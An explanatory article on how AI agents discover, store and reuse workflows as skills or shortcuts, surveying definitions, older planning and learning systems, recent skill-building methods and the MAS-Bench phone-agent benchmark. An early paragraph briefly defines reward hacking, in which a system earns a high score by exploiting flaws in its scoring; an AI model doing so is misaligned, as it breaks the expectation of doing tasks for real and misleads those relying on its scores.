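# Can AI agents discover and store reusable workflows, and how is this tested?

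## What counts as a reusable workflow

A reusable workflow is a procedure that an AI agent stores so that it can carry out similar tasks later without working out every step again. An agent here is a language model that completes a task by acting over many steps in an environment such as a phone, web browser or terminal. Most agents start each task afresh, so even after using the same app fifty times, an agent needs as much reasoning on the next attempt as on the first unless some software saves what it worked out. Researchers have proposed many ways to store this knowledge, and they have begun to measure whether agents can produce it themselves and whether it helps them on later tasks.

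A user asks a phone agent to add a charger, a notebook and coffee filters to a shopping cart. For the charger, the agent taps the search field, types the word, submits the search, opens a result and taps "Add to cart". It repeats these five actions for the notebook and again for the filters, and before each of the fifteen actions the model has to read the screen and decide what to do. Afterwards the agent saves the sequence as add_product, with the product's name as a parameter. The next time, add_product("batteries") replaces five separate decisions. *MAS-Bench* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests Android agents on tasks of this kind, some of which deliberately repeat a sub-task to see whether the agent will make a shortcut for it.

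The model runs inside a harness, the software that passes it screenshots, carries out its taps and keeps files from one task to the next. The harness can also keep the trajectory, a record of what the agent saw, what it did and how the task ended. A routine is any procedure that an agent stores for reuse, such as the saved add_product, and a library is a collection of routines. Two narrower terms are common in the literature. A shortcut is a routine that the agent calls as a single action in place of several ordinary ones. A skill is a routine written as a file of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that the model reads before or during a task.

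A shortcut like add_product is meant to produce the same result as the taps it replaces, with the product actually in the cart. In machine learning, "shortcut" can also refer to two kinds of failure. One is reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, without doing what the designers wanted. The other is relying on a spurious cue, a feature that happened to accompany the right answer in the training data, such as a background that appears in most pictures of one animal.

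### The four-part definition

The most explicit definition comes from Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey whose title is short for "systematization of knowledge". They write "agentic skill" for what is, in general terms, a routine, and define it as

S = (C, π, T, R)

In the table, O stands for what the agent can observe, G for its goals, H for the history of the run so far, A for the basic actions available and Σ for the library.

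| Part | Formal form | In the shopping case |
|---|---|---|
| C, applicability condition | O × G → {0, 1} | The shopping app is available and the user wants to buy something |
| π, policy | O × H → A ∪ Σ | Search, choose a result, add it to the cart |
| T, termination condition | O × H × G → {0, 1} | The cart shows the product, or the search finds nothing |
| R, callable interface | (name, parameters, returns) | add_product, a product name, success or failure |

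C and T are yes-or-no tests. The policy π picks the next action from the current screen and the history. It may pick another routine from Σ instead of a basic action, so routines can be nested.

Jiang and colleagues justify each of the four parts by describing what fails without it. Without C, nothing marks add_product as suitable for "buy batteries" and unsuitable for "compare the prices of batteries", so another part of the system has to make that choice every time. Without T, larger routines cannot build on add_product. For example, a routine called shop_for_list might call add_product once for each item. If the call never signals that it has finished, or that the item is out of stock, shop_for_list has no point at which to move on to the next item. Without R, the steps may exist in the agent's files, but no program can call them with "batteries" as the product. Without π, there is a label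 but no steps to run.

The survey offers this as a useful minimal schema and does not claim to prove that all four parts are necessary. In practice, many systems compute a score between 0 and 1 for C and apply a threshold, and the harness may hold C and T outside the routine. R seems the easiest to do without. *Skill-Pro* (Mi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) builds each skill from only an activation condition, an execution procedure and a termination condition, all written in ordinary language. In the simplest version, the harness picks the skill whose activation condition best matches the present situation, so nothing needs to call the skill with arguments. One skill, StrategicPlanning, applies when a task begins and no feedback is available yet. The agent sets out the possible hypotheses, then takes the action that reduces uncertainty most, and the skill ends once the first feedback arrives.

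The four parts of the definition also don't require a workflow to be any good. A version of add_product that always buys the wrong charger satisfies them, as does one that is slower than tapping.

### Neighbouring things and hard cases

A tool is a single operation with a fixed interface and no decisions inside it. For example, the shop might provide a function that puts a given product number in the cart. The routine add_product may use this tool, but the routine also has to search, choose among the results and recognise that an item is missing. Jiang and colleagues compare the difference to the one between a system call and a library routine in ordinary software. Zhao and colleagues draw the line differently, since their ready-made shortcuts include deep links, which are addresses that open a particular page inside an app and on their own are closer to tools.

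A plan lists the steps for one task, such as "charger first, then notebook, then filters". It normally lasts only until the session ends, and the agent still has to work out how to do each step. A prompt template is fixed text that the harness inserts into the model's input, such as "You are a careful shopper". It can form part of a routine's policy, but by itself it has no condition for use, stopping point or interface.

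Memories of events are harder to separate from routines. An agent may remember that the top search result last Tuesday was an advertisement, and this could well improve its next purchase. Mi and colleagues argue that an agent with only episodic memory has to use its limited context to read old cases and then derive a solution from them again, whereas a procedural skill supplies the steps. The difference is one of degree, because the model in Skill-Pro also reads the text of the skill and generates each action from it.

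Jiang and colleagues include systems that fine-tune a model on successful trajectories, which they describe as internalised skills, but these don't all fit their definition well. The definition allows π to be a trained neural network, so a separate trained controller with a name and a stopping rule fits. A general fine-tune fits less well, because the new behaviour has no interface of its own, and nobody can call it, read it, delete it or hand it to another model. Mi and colleagues treat weight updates as a rival approach, with high training costs and a risk that the model loses earlier abilities. When asking whether agents store workflows, it makes sense to count only what can be stored and removed separately from the rest of the model.

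Four borderline cases put more pressure on the definition.

A recording of screen coordinates ("tap at 540, 1210, then at 300, 88") is best counted as a routine, though a fragile one. It has a policy, and a harness can give it a name, but it stops only when the recording ends, whatever the screen shows, and with no parameters it buys the same charger every time. Zhao and colleagues also count such recordings as routines, and test replays of them alongside "dynamic" shortcuts, which require the model to find the right target on the current screen. Similarly, according to the survey, a web instruction such as "fill in the departure field" is more likely to keep working after the page is redesigned than one that names a particular page element.

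A note that reads "check stock first" is advice rather than a workflow. It gives one step and perhaps a hint of when to take it, but it doesn't define when the job is done, and an agent can't call it. The phone agent MobileAgent-E stores notes like this as Tips, separate from its Shortcuts, which seems right. A workflow can still be short. StrategicPlanning, for example, is hardly longer than such a note but has a beginning and an end.

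A cached answer, such as the charger's price, contains no policy. It saves work until the price changes, but then it doesn't help the agent find the new price.

Finally, a model may write a guide to shopping in an app before it has ever opened the app. If the guide has all four parts, it is a routine, even though it isn't based on the agent's own runs. The definition doesn't cover where a routine came from, so anyone claiming that an agent "discovered" a workflow must also state its origin.

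### Four questions inside the main one

The question of whether agents can discover and store reusable workflows has four parts: whether an agent can notice a pattern, write it down in a general form, find it again when it applies, and do better because of it.

In the shopping case, noticing means seeing that the same five actions recur and only the typed word changes. Writing the routine in a general form means making the product name a parameter and keeping the label "Add to cart" fixed. To find the routine again, the agent has to connect add_product with a request like "we're out of batteries", which mentions neither a cart nor a shop. Doing better means succeeding more often, or using fewer steps, less time or less money, than the same agent without the routine. An agent can manage some of these and fail at others. For example, it may write an excellent routine but never retrieve it,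 or retrieve it reliably but lose time by using it. Jiang and colleagues divide the life of a skill into seven stages, from discovery to evaluation and update, but a test has to check at least these four abilities before we can conclude much about the whole process from its result.

Two well-known benchmarks have names that suggest they test whether agents can discover and store reusable workflows, but they measure something else. *ShortcutsBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024) collected 7,627 shortcuts that people had made for Apple's Shortcuts app, which lets users chain actions from different apps. The shortcuts draw on 1,414 functions from 88 apps and average more than 21 actions each. The researchers had GPT-4o write a user request to match each shortcut, gave models the request and the available functions, and compared the models' choices with the human-made shortcut, which served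 as the answer key. A model under test has to select functions, fill in their parameters and recognise when to ask the user or the system for missing information. It is given none of its own trajectories and saves nothing for later. When filling in parameters, the models had the most trouble extracting the necessary values from the request, which an agent also has to do when it calls a saved routine such as add_product.

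Qiao, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Agentic Workflow Generation*, use "workflow" for a graph of sub-tasks in which the arrows show what must come before what. Their benchmark, WorFBench, gives the model a task description and a list of possible actions and asks for the graph. To score the answer, a program first pairs the model's sub-tasks with those of a reference graph by similarity of meaning. It then finds the largest set of paired sub-tasks, of size k, whose arrows agree in both graphs. Precision is k divided by the number of sub-tasks the model proposed, recall is k divided by the number in the reference, and the score is

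F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the model proposes six sub-tasks, the reference has five and four of them match, precision is 0.67, recall is 0.80 and F1 is about 0.73. GPT-4 averaged 52.47% on this graph score, roughly 15 points below its score for putting the sub-tasks in a simple sequence. Both scores measure planning. Qiao and colleagues also gave the generated graphs to agents as guidance, and the agents did downstream tasks better and faster, but the model had written the graphs from descriptions, not from earlier runs. An agent could therefore score well on either benchmark without ever having turned experience into a routine.

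### What "autonomously" means

Papers often say that agents create routines autonomously, but "autonomously" can describe quite different arrangements. To tell them apart, it helps to ask who decides which tasks the agent practises on, when it writes a routine, whether the routine is sound, and whether it stays in the library. The table compares a skill written by a person with Skill-Pro and with Voyager, a Minecraft agent that writes its skills as code. The description of Voyager comes from Jiang and colleagues.

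| Decision | Hand-written skill | Voyager | Skill-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of practice tasks | A person | A curriculum mechanism that proposes harder and harder tasks | The researchers, through the test environments |
| Trigger for writing | A person | Success at a new task | A batch of finished trajectories |
| Check of the result | A person | Running the code in the game | An automatic test against recorded trajectories |
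| Decision to keep it | A person | Automatic, if the check succeeds | Automatic, with later removal of skills that score badly |

An agent is more autonomous when the model and the harness make more of these decisions. Voyager is more autonomous than Skill-Pro in choosing tasks, and the two are about equal on the rest. In both systems, people set the triggers in advance as rules in the harness, so the model does not decide when a pattern has become worth saving. Both also depend on a success signal from the environment, which is easy to get in a game. A shopping agent would need some way to check that the right charger is in the cart and that it has not ordered duplicates.

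Jiang and colleagues arrange the designs they survey on a scale from skills that people control to skills that create other skills. Looking at each decision separately is more informative, because a system can write routines automatically and still rely on a person to approve each one. They list as an open problem how to discover routines without human-provided task definitions or an explicit success signal. Their literature search ended in February 2025, with one later exception, so that judgement describes the field at that time.

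### Older forms of the idea

The problem of deciding which details of a workflow may vary is more than fifty years old. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) extended STRIPS, a planning program for a mobile robot, to save a finished plan as a macro-operator, a single action that later plans could use whole or in part. In the paper's example, the robot goes from room R1 through a door into room R2 and pushes a box back into R1. Simply replacing each constant in this plan with a parameter causes two problems. If the pushing step only works from R2 into R1, the robot has to enter R2, so that constant must stay. The new plan would also require the robot to start in the room where the box ends up, although no step depends on this; a good general version lets the two rooms differ. The extended program solved both problems by giving each occurrence of a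 constant its own parameter, repeating the proofs that every step's preconditions hold, and keeping only the restrictions that those proofs required. It stored the preconditions for the whole plan and for each remaining part of it, so that during execution the robot could skip steps that had become unnecessary or repeat one that had failed. A language model that writes add_product faces the same choice between constants and parameters, but it usually has no formal model of the app to prove this with, so it has to judge from its trajectories what may vary.

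Soar, a general problem-solving program, learns by a process called chunking. When its rules do not settle what to do next, it reaches an impasse and sets up a subgoal to resolve it. *Chunking in Soar* (Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell, 1985) describes how the program then saves a rule linking the circumstances of the subgoal to its result, and applies that rule in similar circumstances instead of repeating the processing. A chunk therefore resembles a cached answer, and Laird and colleagues group chunking with stored function results as well as with the macro-operators of STRIPS. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, the corresponding idea is the option. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) defines options as closed-loop policies for acting over a period of time, with examples such as picking up an object and going to lunch. "Closed-loop" means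 that each action depends on what the program currently observes, which is not true of a recording of screen coordinates. An option consists of the states in which it may start, a policy and a termination condition, which correspond to C, π and T. Jiang and colleagues added R because a reinforcement learner picks options through a higher-level policy rather than calling them by name. People may supply options in advance or the program may learn them. Sutton and colleagues left open the macro-utility problem, which is whether stored macros save more effort than they add.

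## How an agent turns its past runs into a routine

A language-model agent has no formal model like the one STRIPS had, so it has to build its routines from trajectories. Recent systems draw on roughly eight steps: collecting trajectories, judging which ones succeeded, cutting them into sub-tasks, finding what recurs, replacing specifics with parameters, stating when the routine applies, testing it and storing it. Few carry out all eight, and some change the order.

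### Two shopping runs, step by step

Suppose the harness has kept the trajectories of two requests, one for a charger and one for coffee filters.

| Run A: "Get me a USB-C charger" | Run B: "We need coffee filters" |
|---|---|
| Tap the search field | Tap the search field |
| Type "USB-C charger" | Type "coffee filters" |
| Submit the search | Submit the search |
| | Close a pop-up that offers a discount |
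| Tap the first result | Tap the second result (the first is an advertisement) |
| Tap "Add to cart" | Tap "Add to cart" |
| End: the cart holds one charger | End: the cart holds one pack of filters |

Two runs give a system little evidence for a routine. It can wait until users have asked for more products, or it can produce extra runs itself. *ReUseIt* (Liu, Sra and colleagues, 2026) produces extra runs for web tasks. A language model varies the details of the user's task. In a flight search, for example, it changes the date or the cabin class, switches from a one-way to a return ticket, and moves to a different booking site. The agent then runs the original task and each variation five times. For the shopping case, this would add runs with other products, with collection instead of delivery, and in another shop's app.

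Someone or something then has to decide which runs succeeded, since a live website usually doesn't report it. In their evaluation, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o judge each run from the task, the agent's answer and the last three screenshots. A person who checked 45 of these verdicts agreed with 77.8% of them, and judged about 15% of the runs that GPT-4o had passed to be failures. A system that used this judge to choose its examples would therefore copy some failed runs. The contents of the cart show whether the two shopping runs succeeded.

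Failed runs can be useful too. In *SkillRL* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a stronger "teacher" model writes down where each failed run went wrong, which reasoning or action was at fault, what the agent should have done, and what general principle would prevent a similar failure. Suppose that in a third run, the agent was shopping for a notebook but put an advertised diary in the cart because it tapped the top result. That failure would explain why the agent skipped the top result in run B, which could otherwise look like chance.

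If the user had asked for all three products at once, one trajectory would contain the same sub-task three times, and the system would have to find where each begins and ends. In a shopping task, a natural place to split the trajectory is after each change to the cart. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library*, avoid this step. Their agent, trained with a method called SAGE, writes a function for part of the task and calls it immediately, so each function already marks out a sub-task. Voyager and two web agents, Agent Workflow Memory and Agent Skill Induction, define their routines after the task has ended. The model can then use the whole run to select what to keep, but Wang and colleagues point out that on long tasks the text needed to define the routines may no longer fit in the model's context.

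The two shopping runs share five actions, and only run B includes closing the pop-up. A program can make the same comparison across hundreds of runs. *FlowScout* (Hao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses process mining, a set of techniques for recovering a process from event logs. It treats each past task as a case and each tool call as an event, and recovers the most common pattern of calls, including branches, parallel steps and repeats. Many other systems instead give the trajectories to a language model and prompt it to find the pattern.

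The agent next deals with everything that differs, or might differ, between runs. The search text becomes a parameter, and the label "Add to cart" stays fixed. The chosen result was first in run A and second in run B, but neither user asked for a position, so the routine needs a rule for choosing a result. The agent bought one item in both runs, which doesn't show whether the routine should always buy one.

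The model also has to state when the routine applies and when it has finished, the C and T in the definition by Jiang and colleagues. The result might look like this:

```
add_product(product) -> added / not found / failed

Use when:   the shopping app is open and the user wants
            to buy a named product
Steps:      1. Tap the search field, type {product}, submit.
            2. If a pop-up covers the results, close it.
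            3. Open the first result that matches {product}
               and is not an advertisement.
            4. Tap "Add to cart".
Stop when:  the cart shows {product}      -> added
            no result matches {product}   -> not found
            the cart is unchanged         -> failed
```

Neither successful run ended in "not found" or "failed", so the model added those endings from general knowledge. A good test would therefore include a product that the shop doesn't sell and one that appears in none of the runs, such as batteries. After the test with batteries, the cart should hold exactly one more item. If the routine does well, the harness stores it with its "use when" line, which the harness can later compare with a new request.

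### Four forms of output

The simplest routine an agent can store is a list of taps with their screen coordinates. The harness can replay the list quickly and cheaply because it doesn't need to call the model. But in run B, replaying the list would have tapped the pop-up instead of the search result.

A more robust replay stores a description or picture of each target and finds it on the current screen before tapping. It still works after a button has moved, but it has to search the screen at every step and can't choose between two results. Two phone agents from 2025 write their own shortcuts. AppAgentX looks for action sequences that recur in its history and replaces each with a single higher-level action. Mobile-Agent-E writes shortcuts after it finishes a task, each with a precondition and a fixed series of basic operations. MAS-Bench tested how well Mobile-Agent-E's shortcuts work for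 a different agent.

An agent can store a routine as program code, which can contain loops and conditions and run with one call. Wang and colleagues credit Voyager, from 2023, with pioneering the skill library. In 2025, Agent Skill Induction wrote programs for websites, combining basic actions such as clicking into larger ones such as searching for a product. SkillWeaver, from the same year, also turned practice on a website into programs that an agent can call. Code works best where the agent has stable functions to build on, whereas on a phone screen the program still has to find the button.

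Code doesn't have to settle every decision in advance. FlowScout compiles its workflow into a Python script in which some steps call real tools and others call a language model, for example to plan at the start or to write the answer at the end. The script also leaves the choice of tool and its inputs until it runs. Hao and colleagues score each run by

TC = L / max(K, K′)

where K is the number of tool calls in a validated log, K′ is the number that the workflow made, and L is the length of the longest series of matching calls in the same order. If the log has four calls and the workflow makes five, of which three match, TC is 0.6. On tasks about finance, sport, travel and weather, FlowScout's workflows scored at least 92.69% higher than the three methods it was up against. Their results also varied 62.09% less between repeated runs than those of ReAct, an agent that decides on each action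 as it goes. But they cost at least 24.12% more to run than ReAct and AFlow, another workflow generator. The stored workflow made the agent more reliable, not cheaper.

Written instructions leave the most to the model. *Bilevel Optimization of Agent Skills via Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard format, a folder with a file called SKILL.md. The file has a short header with the skill's name and description, followed by a body of instructions. The folder may also contain scripts, reference documents and templates. The harness loads only the header at first, adds the body when the agent activates the skill, and opens the other files as needed. A model that reads instructions can deal with an unexpected pop-up, and a different model can use the same file. However, the model still has to choose each action, so the shopping task may still take fifteen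 decisions. The model can also misread or ignore the instructions.

Agent Workflow Memory (2024) belongs mostly to this group. It finds workflows that recur in an agent's past web runs and adds them to the agent's memory as guidance. Liu and colleagues cite a 24.6% gain in success on Mind2Web, a benchmark of web tasks, along with fewer steps, but they don't say whether the gain is relative or in percentage points.

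The level of detail in the stored routine also matters. On fifteen web tasks, Liu and colleagues found that an agent given only the task succeeded 24.2% of the time. The success rate was 41.4% when the agent could also read a detailed record of an earlier success, and 48.6% when it could instead read a short plan drawn from such a success. The detailed record helped on the original task but helped less on variations of it. The model read the record and chose its own actions rather than replaying the recorded ones exactly.

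### Adding checks from failures

The workflows in ReUseIt add checks and fallbacks to a plan. The main sequence of steps comes from successful runs. From the failed runs, a language model derives conditions to check before or after an action, such as whether a field shows the value the agent has just typed. The model then writes a fallback based on how successful runs got through the same step. In the shopping case, the agent would check that the cart had changed after it tapped "Add to cart" and, if not, close any pop-up and tap again.

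During a later run, a model looks at a screenshot and answers yes or no to each check. If the answer is no, the agent retries the step using the fallback, up to three times, and then asks the user. With these workflows, success on the fifteen tasks rose to 70.1%. When Liu and colleagues removed the fallbacks but kept the checks and the three retries, success was 50.1%, hardly more than with the plan alone. Without a suggested alternative, the agents tended to repeat their first mistake.

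It is less clear how far the workflows generalise. Liu and colleagues describe the test variations as unseen, but their agent runs the original task and its variations, then builds the workflow from those runs. If the test used the same variations, the 70.1% partly measures repetition. The runs also take time. One flight search lasted about 2 minutes 38 seconds, so twenty in sequence came to nearly 53 minutes, though the agent can do them in parallel.

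### Merging hundreds of runs into one skill

ReUseIt builds a workflow for one family of near-identical tasks, while *Trace2Skill* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) writes a single skill for a whole class of tasks, such as editing spreadsheets. It starts from either a skill that people wrote or a draft that the model wrote without any practice. The algorithm then works as follows.

1. The agent attempts each of 200 spreadsheet tasks once with the starting skill, and the benchmark's checker marks each trajectory as correct or incorrect.
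2. Copies of the same model each read one trajectory and propose a "patch", an edit to the starting skill. A copy that reads a success does this in one pass. A copy that reads a failure can open the files, compare the output with the correct answer and try out a fix. If it can't explain the failure, the system discards that trajectory.
3. The model merges up to B patches into one, removing duplicates and resolving conflicts. It then merges the results in the same way until a single patch remains.
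4. A program applies this patch to the skill. It rejects edits to files that don't exist, holds back edits that clash and checks the format.

For a set of |P| patches, the merging takes

levels = ⌈log_B |P|⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. Ni and colleagues set B to 32. In one case the model proposed 323 patches, so the first level reduces them to eleven and the second to one.

Under the merging instructions, the model should prefer advice that recurs across patches, since a lesson from many runs is more likely to be about the task than about one file. Of the 323 patches, 55.1% included advice to recalculate formulas after a change and check the values, 42.7% to reopen the finished file and inspect every target cell, and 16.4% to edit the structure carefully, such as by deleting rows from the bottom up so that the remaining row numbers don't shift. The model moved rarer advice into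 13 reference files. In a shopping skill, for example, "skip advertisements" would probably stay in the main file, while advice about one shop's discount pop-up would go into a reference file.

On 200 held-out spreadsheet tasks, the larger of two Qwen models succeeded 27.67% of the time without a skill and 48.33% with Anthropic's official spreadsheet skill. Revising that skill with Trace2Skill raised the rate to 69.83%. When Trace2Skill revised a skill the model had drafted itself, the rate rose from 26.17% to 40.17%. The gain for the official skill was large but varied considerably, with a standard deviation of 9.53 points over three repetitions.

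A skill can evidently help with a related task while doing little for the one it came from. The largest gain that Ni and colleagues report is 57.65 points, on questions about tables from Wikipedia. The skill that produced it, which the smaller model wrote and the larger one used, raised success on the held-out spreadsheet tasks by only 1 point. On a broader spreadsheet test, it lowered the share of sub-problems solved by 7.7 points.

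Two versions of the algorithm, both using only failures, were compared to test whether it helps to let the model open files and test fixes while diagnosing a failure. Starting from the model's own draft, the version that allowed this produced a skill that scored 49.00% on the held-out tasks, against 27.17% when the model had to diagnose each failure from the log alone in a single call. When both versions analysed the same 33 failures, their diagnoses strongly agreed on only four. If the log contained a parsing error, the log-only version attributed the failure to it in 57% of cases, compared with 14% for the fuller analysis. Starting from the official skill, however, the log-only version did slightly better on the same test, with 67.00% against 65.83%. The fuller analysis also relies on having the correct answer, which a shopping agent normally lacks.

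Ni and colleagues also tried editing the skill after every trajectory, so that each edit built on the previous ones. This took about an hour and reached 61.83% success, while the merge took three minutes and reached 65.83%. The difference in success is within the variation between repetitions, so the merge's time saving is better supported than its higher success rate.

Another experiment added patches one at a time and kept those that did best on a small validation set. One patch turned 57 failures into successes and 21 successes into failures, while another fixed 26 tasks and broke 46. Advice that is right about the run it came from can still mislead the agent on other tasks, and re-running the original task once would not reveal this.

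### Training a model to write and use routines

ReUseIt, FlowScout and Trace2Skill leave the model unchanged. Reinforcement learning changes the model to make it better at writing routines, using them, or both. A common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, and training makes the actions in its better attempts more likely and those in its worse attempts less likely.

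An ordinary reward for finishing a task gives the model no reason to write a function that will help next time. SAGE therefore trains on pairs of similar tasks, such as buying a charger and then a notebook, and keeps any function from the first task available for the second. Let r₁ and r₂ be the ordinary rewards for the two tasks, between 0 and 1, where 1 means success. Let b be 1 if the model succeeds at the second task and uses a function from the first, and 0 otherwise. The rewards are then

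R₁ = r₁ + b if r₁ = 1, and R₁ = r₁ otherwise

R₂ = r₂ + b

| What happens | R₁ | R₂ |
|---|---|---|
| The agent buys both products and reuses its function | 2 | 2 |
| The agent buys both products without reusing it | 1 | 1 |
| The agent buys the charger, reuses the function and fails to buy the notebook | 1 | 0 |
| The agent fails to buy the charger but buys the notebook with the function | 0 | 2 |

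The table is based on the assumption that a failed purchase earns nothing. If four attempts at the pair earn 2, 1, 1 and 0 for the charger, the average is 1. Training then favours the attempt that scored 2, whose function proved useful later, over those that only bought the charger. Responses that end the task without providing code receive a penalty of 1.

Wang and colleagues tested this on AppWorld, a set of simulated apps in which each scenario has three similar tasks. The agent completed all three tasks in 60.7% of scenarios, compared with 51.8% after ordinary GRPO without a library. It took an average of 12.1 steps instead of 16.4 and generated 1,475 tokens (units of text) instead of 3,613. Success on individual tasks improved much less than token use, rising from 69.2% to 72.0%.

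The set-up made this easier in two ways. Before reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on good trajectories from more advanced models, because it had trouble following the instructions for using a library. Some of the improvement may come from this fine-tuning. In the main test, the harness also used information about which tasks belonged to the same scenario to offer only functions from that scenario, so the agent didn't have to search a mixed library for the right one.

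Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Skill1*, include the search in the training. A single model writes a search query, ranks the skills that come back, uses the top one and afterwards writes a new skill. Each skill s has a running score U(s), which the system updates after every attempt for which it retrieved the skill:

U(s) ← (1 − α) U(s) + α r

Here r is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and α sets how quickly old results lose weight. The model earns a reward for ranking skills in the order of their scores. Its reward for writing a new skill is r − Û, where Û is the highest score among the retrieved skills. If the best retrieved shopping skill has a score of 0.9, a success earns only 0.1, because the library already covers the case well. If the best score is 0.3, the same success earns 0.7.

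On ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, the model trained with a library succeeded 97.5% of the time. When Shi and colleagues trained it without a library, it reached 80.9%, while GiGPO, a different training method with no library, reached 90.8% with the same base model. The library therefore appears to add 16.6 or 6.7 percentage points, depending on the comparison. Each training step took roughly 1.3 to 1.7 times as long as with ordinary GRPO.

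In SkillRL, OpenAI's o3 writes the skills and demonstrates how to use them, and a much smaller model learns to act on them. When the small model does badly on some type of task during training, o3 reads the failures and adds or revises skills. Xia and colleagues report 89.9% on ALFWorld, against 77.6% for ordinary GRPO. This is good evidence that a model can learn to use skills, but the small model didn't discover them.

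The survey *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* (2026) raises the wider problem that rewards for finishing tasks mix the quality of the skills with the ability of the agent. After training, a higher score may mean that the library improved, or that the model would now do better even without it. Training a second model without a library, as Shi and colleagues did, doesn't fully separate these effects, because the two models learn different things. A more direct test would be to take the library away from the trained model, or to give it to a model without that training.

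### What a routine must pass before storage

Systems differ in how much evidence they require before they keep a routine. Trace2Skill checks only the format of the finished skill, because testing every patch would take a lot of compute. The SAGE agent saves any function that runs without an error, so it would save one that put the wrong charger in the cart. Skill1 stores a skill only after a successful run, but the model writes the skill after that run, so the success doesn't show that the skill is right. From run A, the model could wrongly conclude that the agent should always open the first result.

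Running the routine is a stronger test. Voyager runs its code in the game and then checks whether the task is complete. Agent Skill Induction tries the task again with the new program and keeps the program if it works. This would catch a misspelt button label or a missing step, but not a routine that fails on other products, because the test repeats the case the routine came from.

FlowScout comes closer to testing that. It divides past records into one set for building and improving workflows and another for choosing among them, and it keeps the version that does best on the second set. Skill-Pro gets some of the same benefit without new runs. For each recorded action a in situation s, Mi and colleagues calculate

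ρ = P(a | s, new skill) / P(a | s, old skill)

where P is the probability that the model would take the action after reading the skill. They combine this ratio with a measure of how much better or worse than usual the run went from that point on. A revised shopping skill should make the model less likely to tap the advertisement in the failed notebook run and more likely to tap the second result in run B. The method can only assess actions that the agent has already tried, so a new and better way of shopping would get no credit for the steps that make it new. All these tests concern whether a routine works, and a routine that passes may still be unsafe.

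These systems also differ in how autonomous they are. The table shows where each gets its practice tasks, who writes the routine, and who or what judges whether a run succeeded.

| System | Practice tasks | Writer | Judge of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | An automatic curriculum | The agent's model | The agent's own verification |
| ReUseIt | One task from a user, which a model varies | A language model | A language model, in the main evaluation |
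| FlowScout | Past records with validated tool calls | A mining program, then a search over changes | Reference answers and logs |
| Trace2Skill | A training set | The agent's model | The benchmark, with correct answers |
| SAGE | A training set of similar tasks | The model in training | The simulated apps |
| SkillRL | A training set | A stronger teacher model | The test environment |
| Skill1 | A training set | The model in training | The test environment |

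SkillWeaver is close to Voyager because it explores a website and proposes its own practice tasks. Agent Workflow Memory, Agent Skill Induction, Mobile-Agent-E and AppAgentX write their routines automatically but learn from tasks set by people or taken from benchmarks. Among the systems in the table, only Voyager and ReUseIt judge success in a way that could work on an ordinary shopping app, which has no prepared answers. ReUseIt's judge disagreed with a person on more than a fifth of the runs the person checked.

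## Testing generated shortcuts by giving them to another agent

MAS-Bench tests whether shortcuts made by one agent help another. It gives the shortcuts to the second agent and measures how that agent's results change. A system can also check a new routine by running it again, but this doesn't test whether the routine would help an agent that had no part in writing it. Zhao and colleagues published the full version in July 2026 at ACL, a conference on computational linguistics.

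### The tasks and the ready-made shortcuts

The benchmark has 139 tasks in 11 Android apps, including Amazon, Gmail, YouTube and Google Maps. Of these, 92 need only one app and 47 need several, for example to find a place on a map and email it to someone. Three experienced users did every task using only taps, swipes and typing, and the human baseline for each task is the fewest steps any of them needed. The baseline averages 9.27 steps for single-app tasks and 17.66 for cross-app tasks. The agents use test accounts on an emulated phone that returns to the same saved state after each task.

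Zhao and colleagues prepared 88 shortcuts for these apps. Eleven are API calls, commands that an app accepts directly from Android. For example, open_cart() opens the Amazon cart from any screen. Another 70 are deep links, such as one that opens Amazon's search results for a given product without tapping the search field. The other seven are scripts that combine taps, API calls and deep links to do a longer sub-task, such as adding an item with particular options to the cart. The scripts find each button in the UI tree, the structured list of everything on the screen, so they still work if the button moves. The researchers tested all 88 shortcuts on at least five versions of each app, released over six months, and all kept working.

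This library is deliberately incomplete. Every task has at least one usable shortcut, but no shortcut can finish a task alone, so the agent has to combine them with ordinary taps. Some tasks also contain a repeated sub-task that the library has no shortcut for, and about 37% of the single-app tasks extend an earlier task by adding a requirement. An agent that makes its own shortcuts should have an advantage on these tasks.

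Most agents do better with the ready-made shortcut library. T3A, an agent that reads the UI tree as text, went from 45.3% to 55.4% success on the 139 tasks, and MobileAgentV2, which works from screenshots, went from 35.2% to 63.3%. The model GLM-4.5V had the highest success rate with shortcuts, 68.3%, up from 52.6% without them. ScaleCUA-32B, a model specialised in operating screens, never called a shortcut, and its success rate fell from 23.1% to 21.6%. The second part of the benchmark tests whether agents can make shortcuts themselves.

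### One agent writes and another uses

For this part, Zhao and colleagues drew half of the tasks at random, 46 single-app and 23 cross-app. In the first stage, an agent called M3A works on the tasks with Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro as its model. After each task, the researchers give the same model the instruction, all the actions and the reasoning behind each action, and prompt it to write shortcuts. They collect three kinds:

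- A whole-task replay repeats every action of a finished task in one call. One example searches Chrome for a given query, opens the third result and then clears the browsing history.
- A sub-task replay covers a shorter piece, so the same run gives one shortcut for searching and another for clearing the history.
- A dynamic shortcut describes each target in words, such as "the search button".

A fourth library consists of shortcuts that Mobile-Agent-E wrote. The four libraries contain 39, 46, 45 and 36 shortcuts respectively.

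In the second stage, T3A attempts the tasks with each library in turn, with no shortcuts, and with the ready-made shortcuts. The researchers first translate every shortcut into actions that T3A can carry out.

The same agent, T3A, uses every library because an agent's score with its own library would depend on both the shortcuts and the agent's general ability. Mobile-Agent-E's own score, for example, would have been a misleading measure of its shortcuts. They gave T3A the highest success rate of the four generated libraries, but as a complete agent Mobile-Agent-E succeeded on only 25.9% of the 139 tasks, about half of M3A's 50.3%, and often stopped early because of errors.

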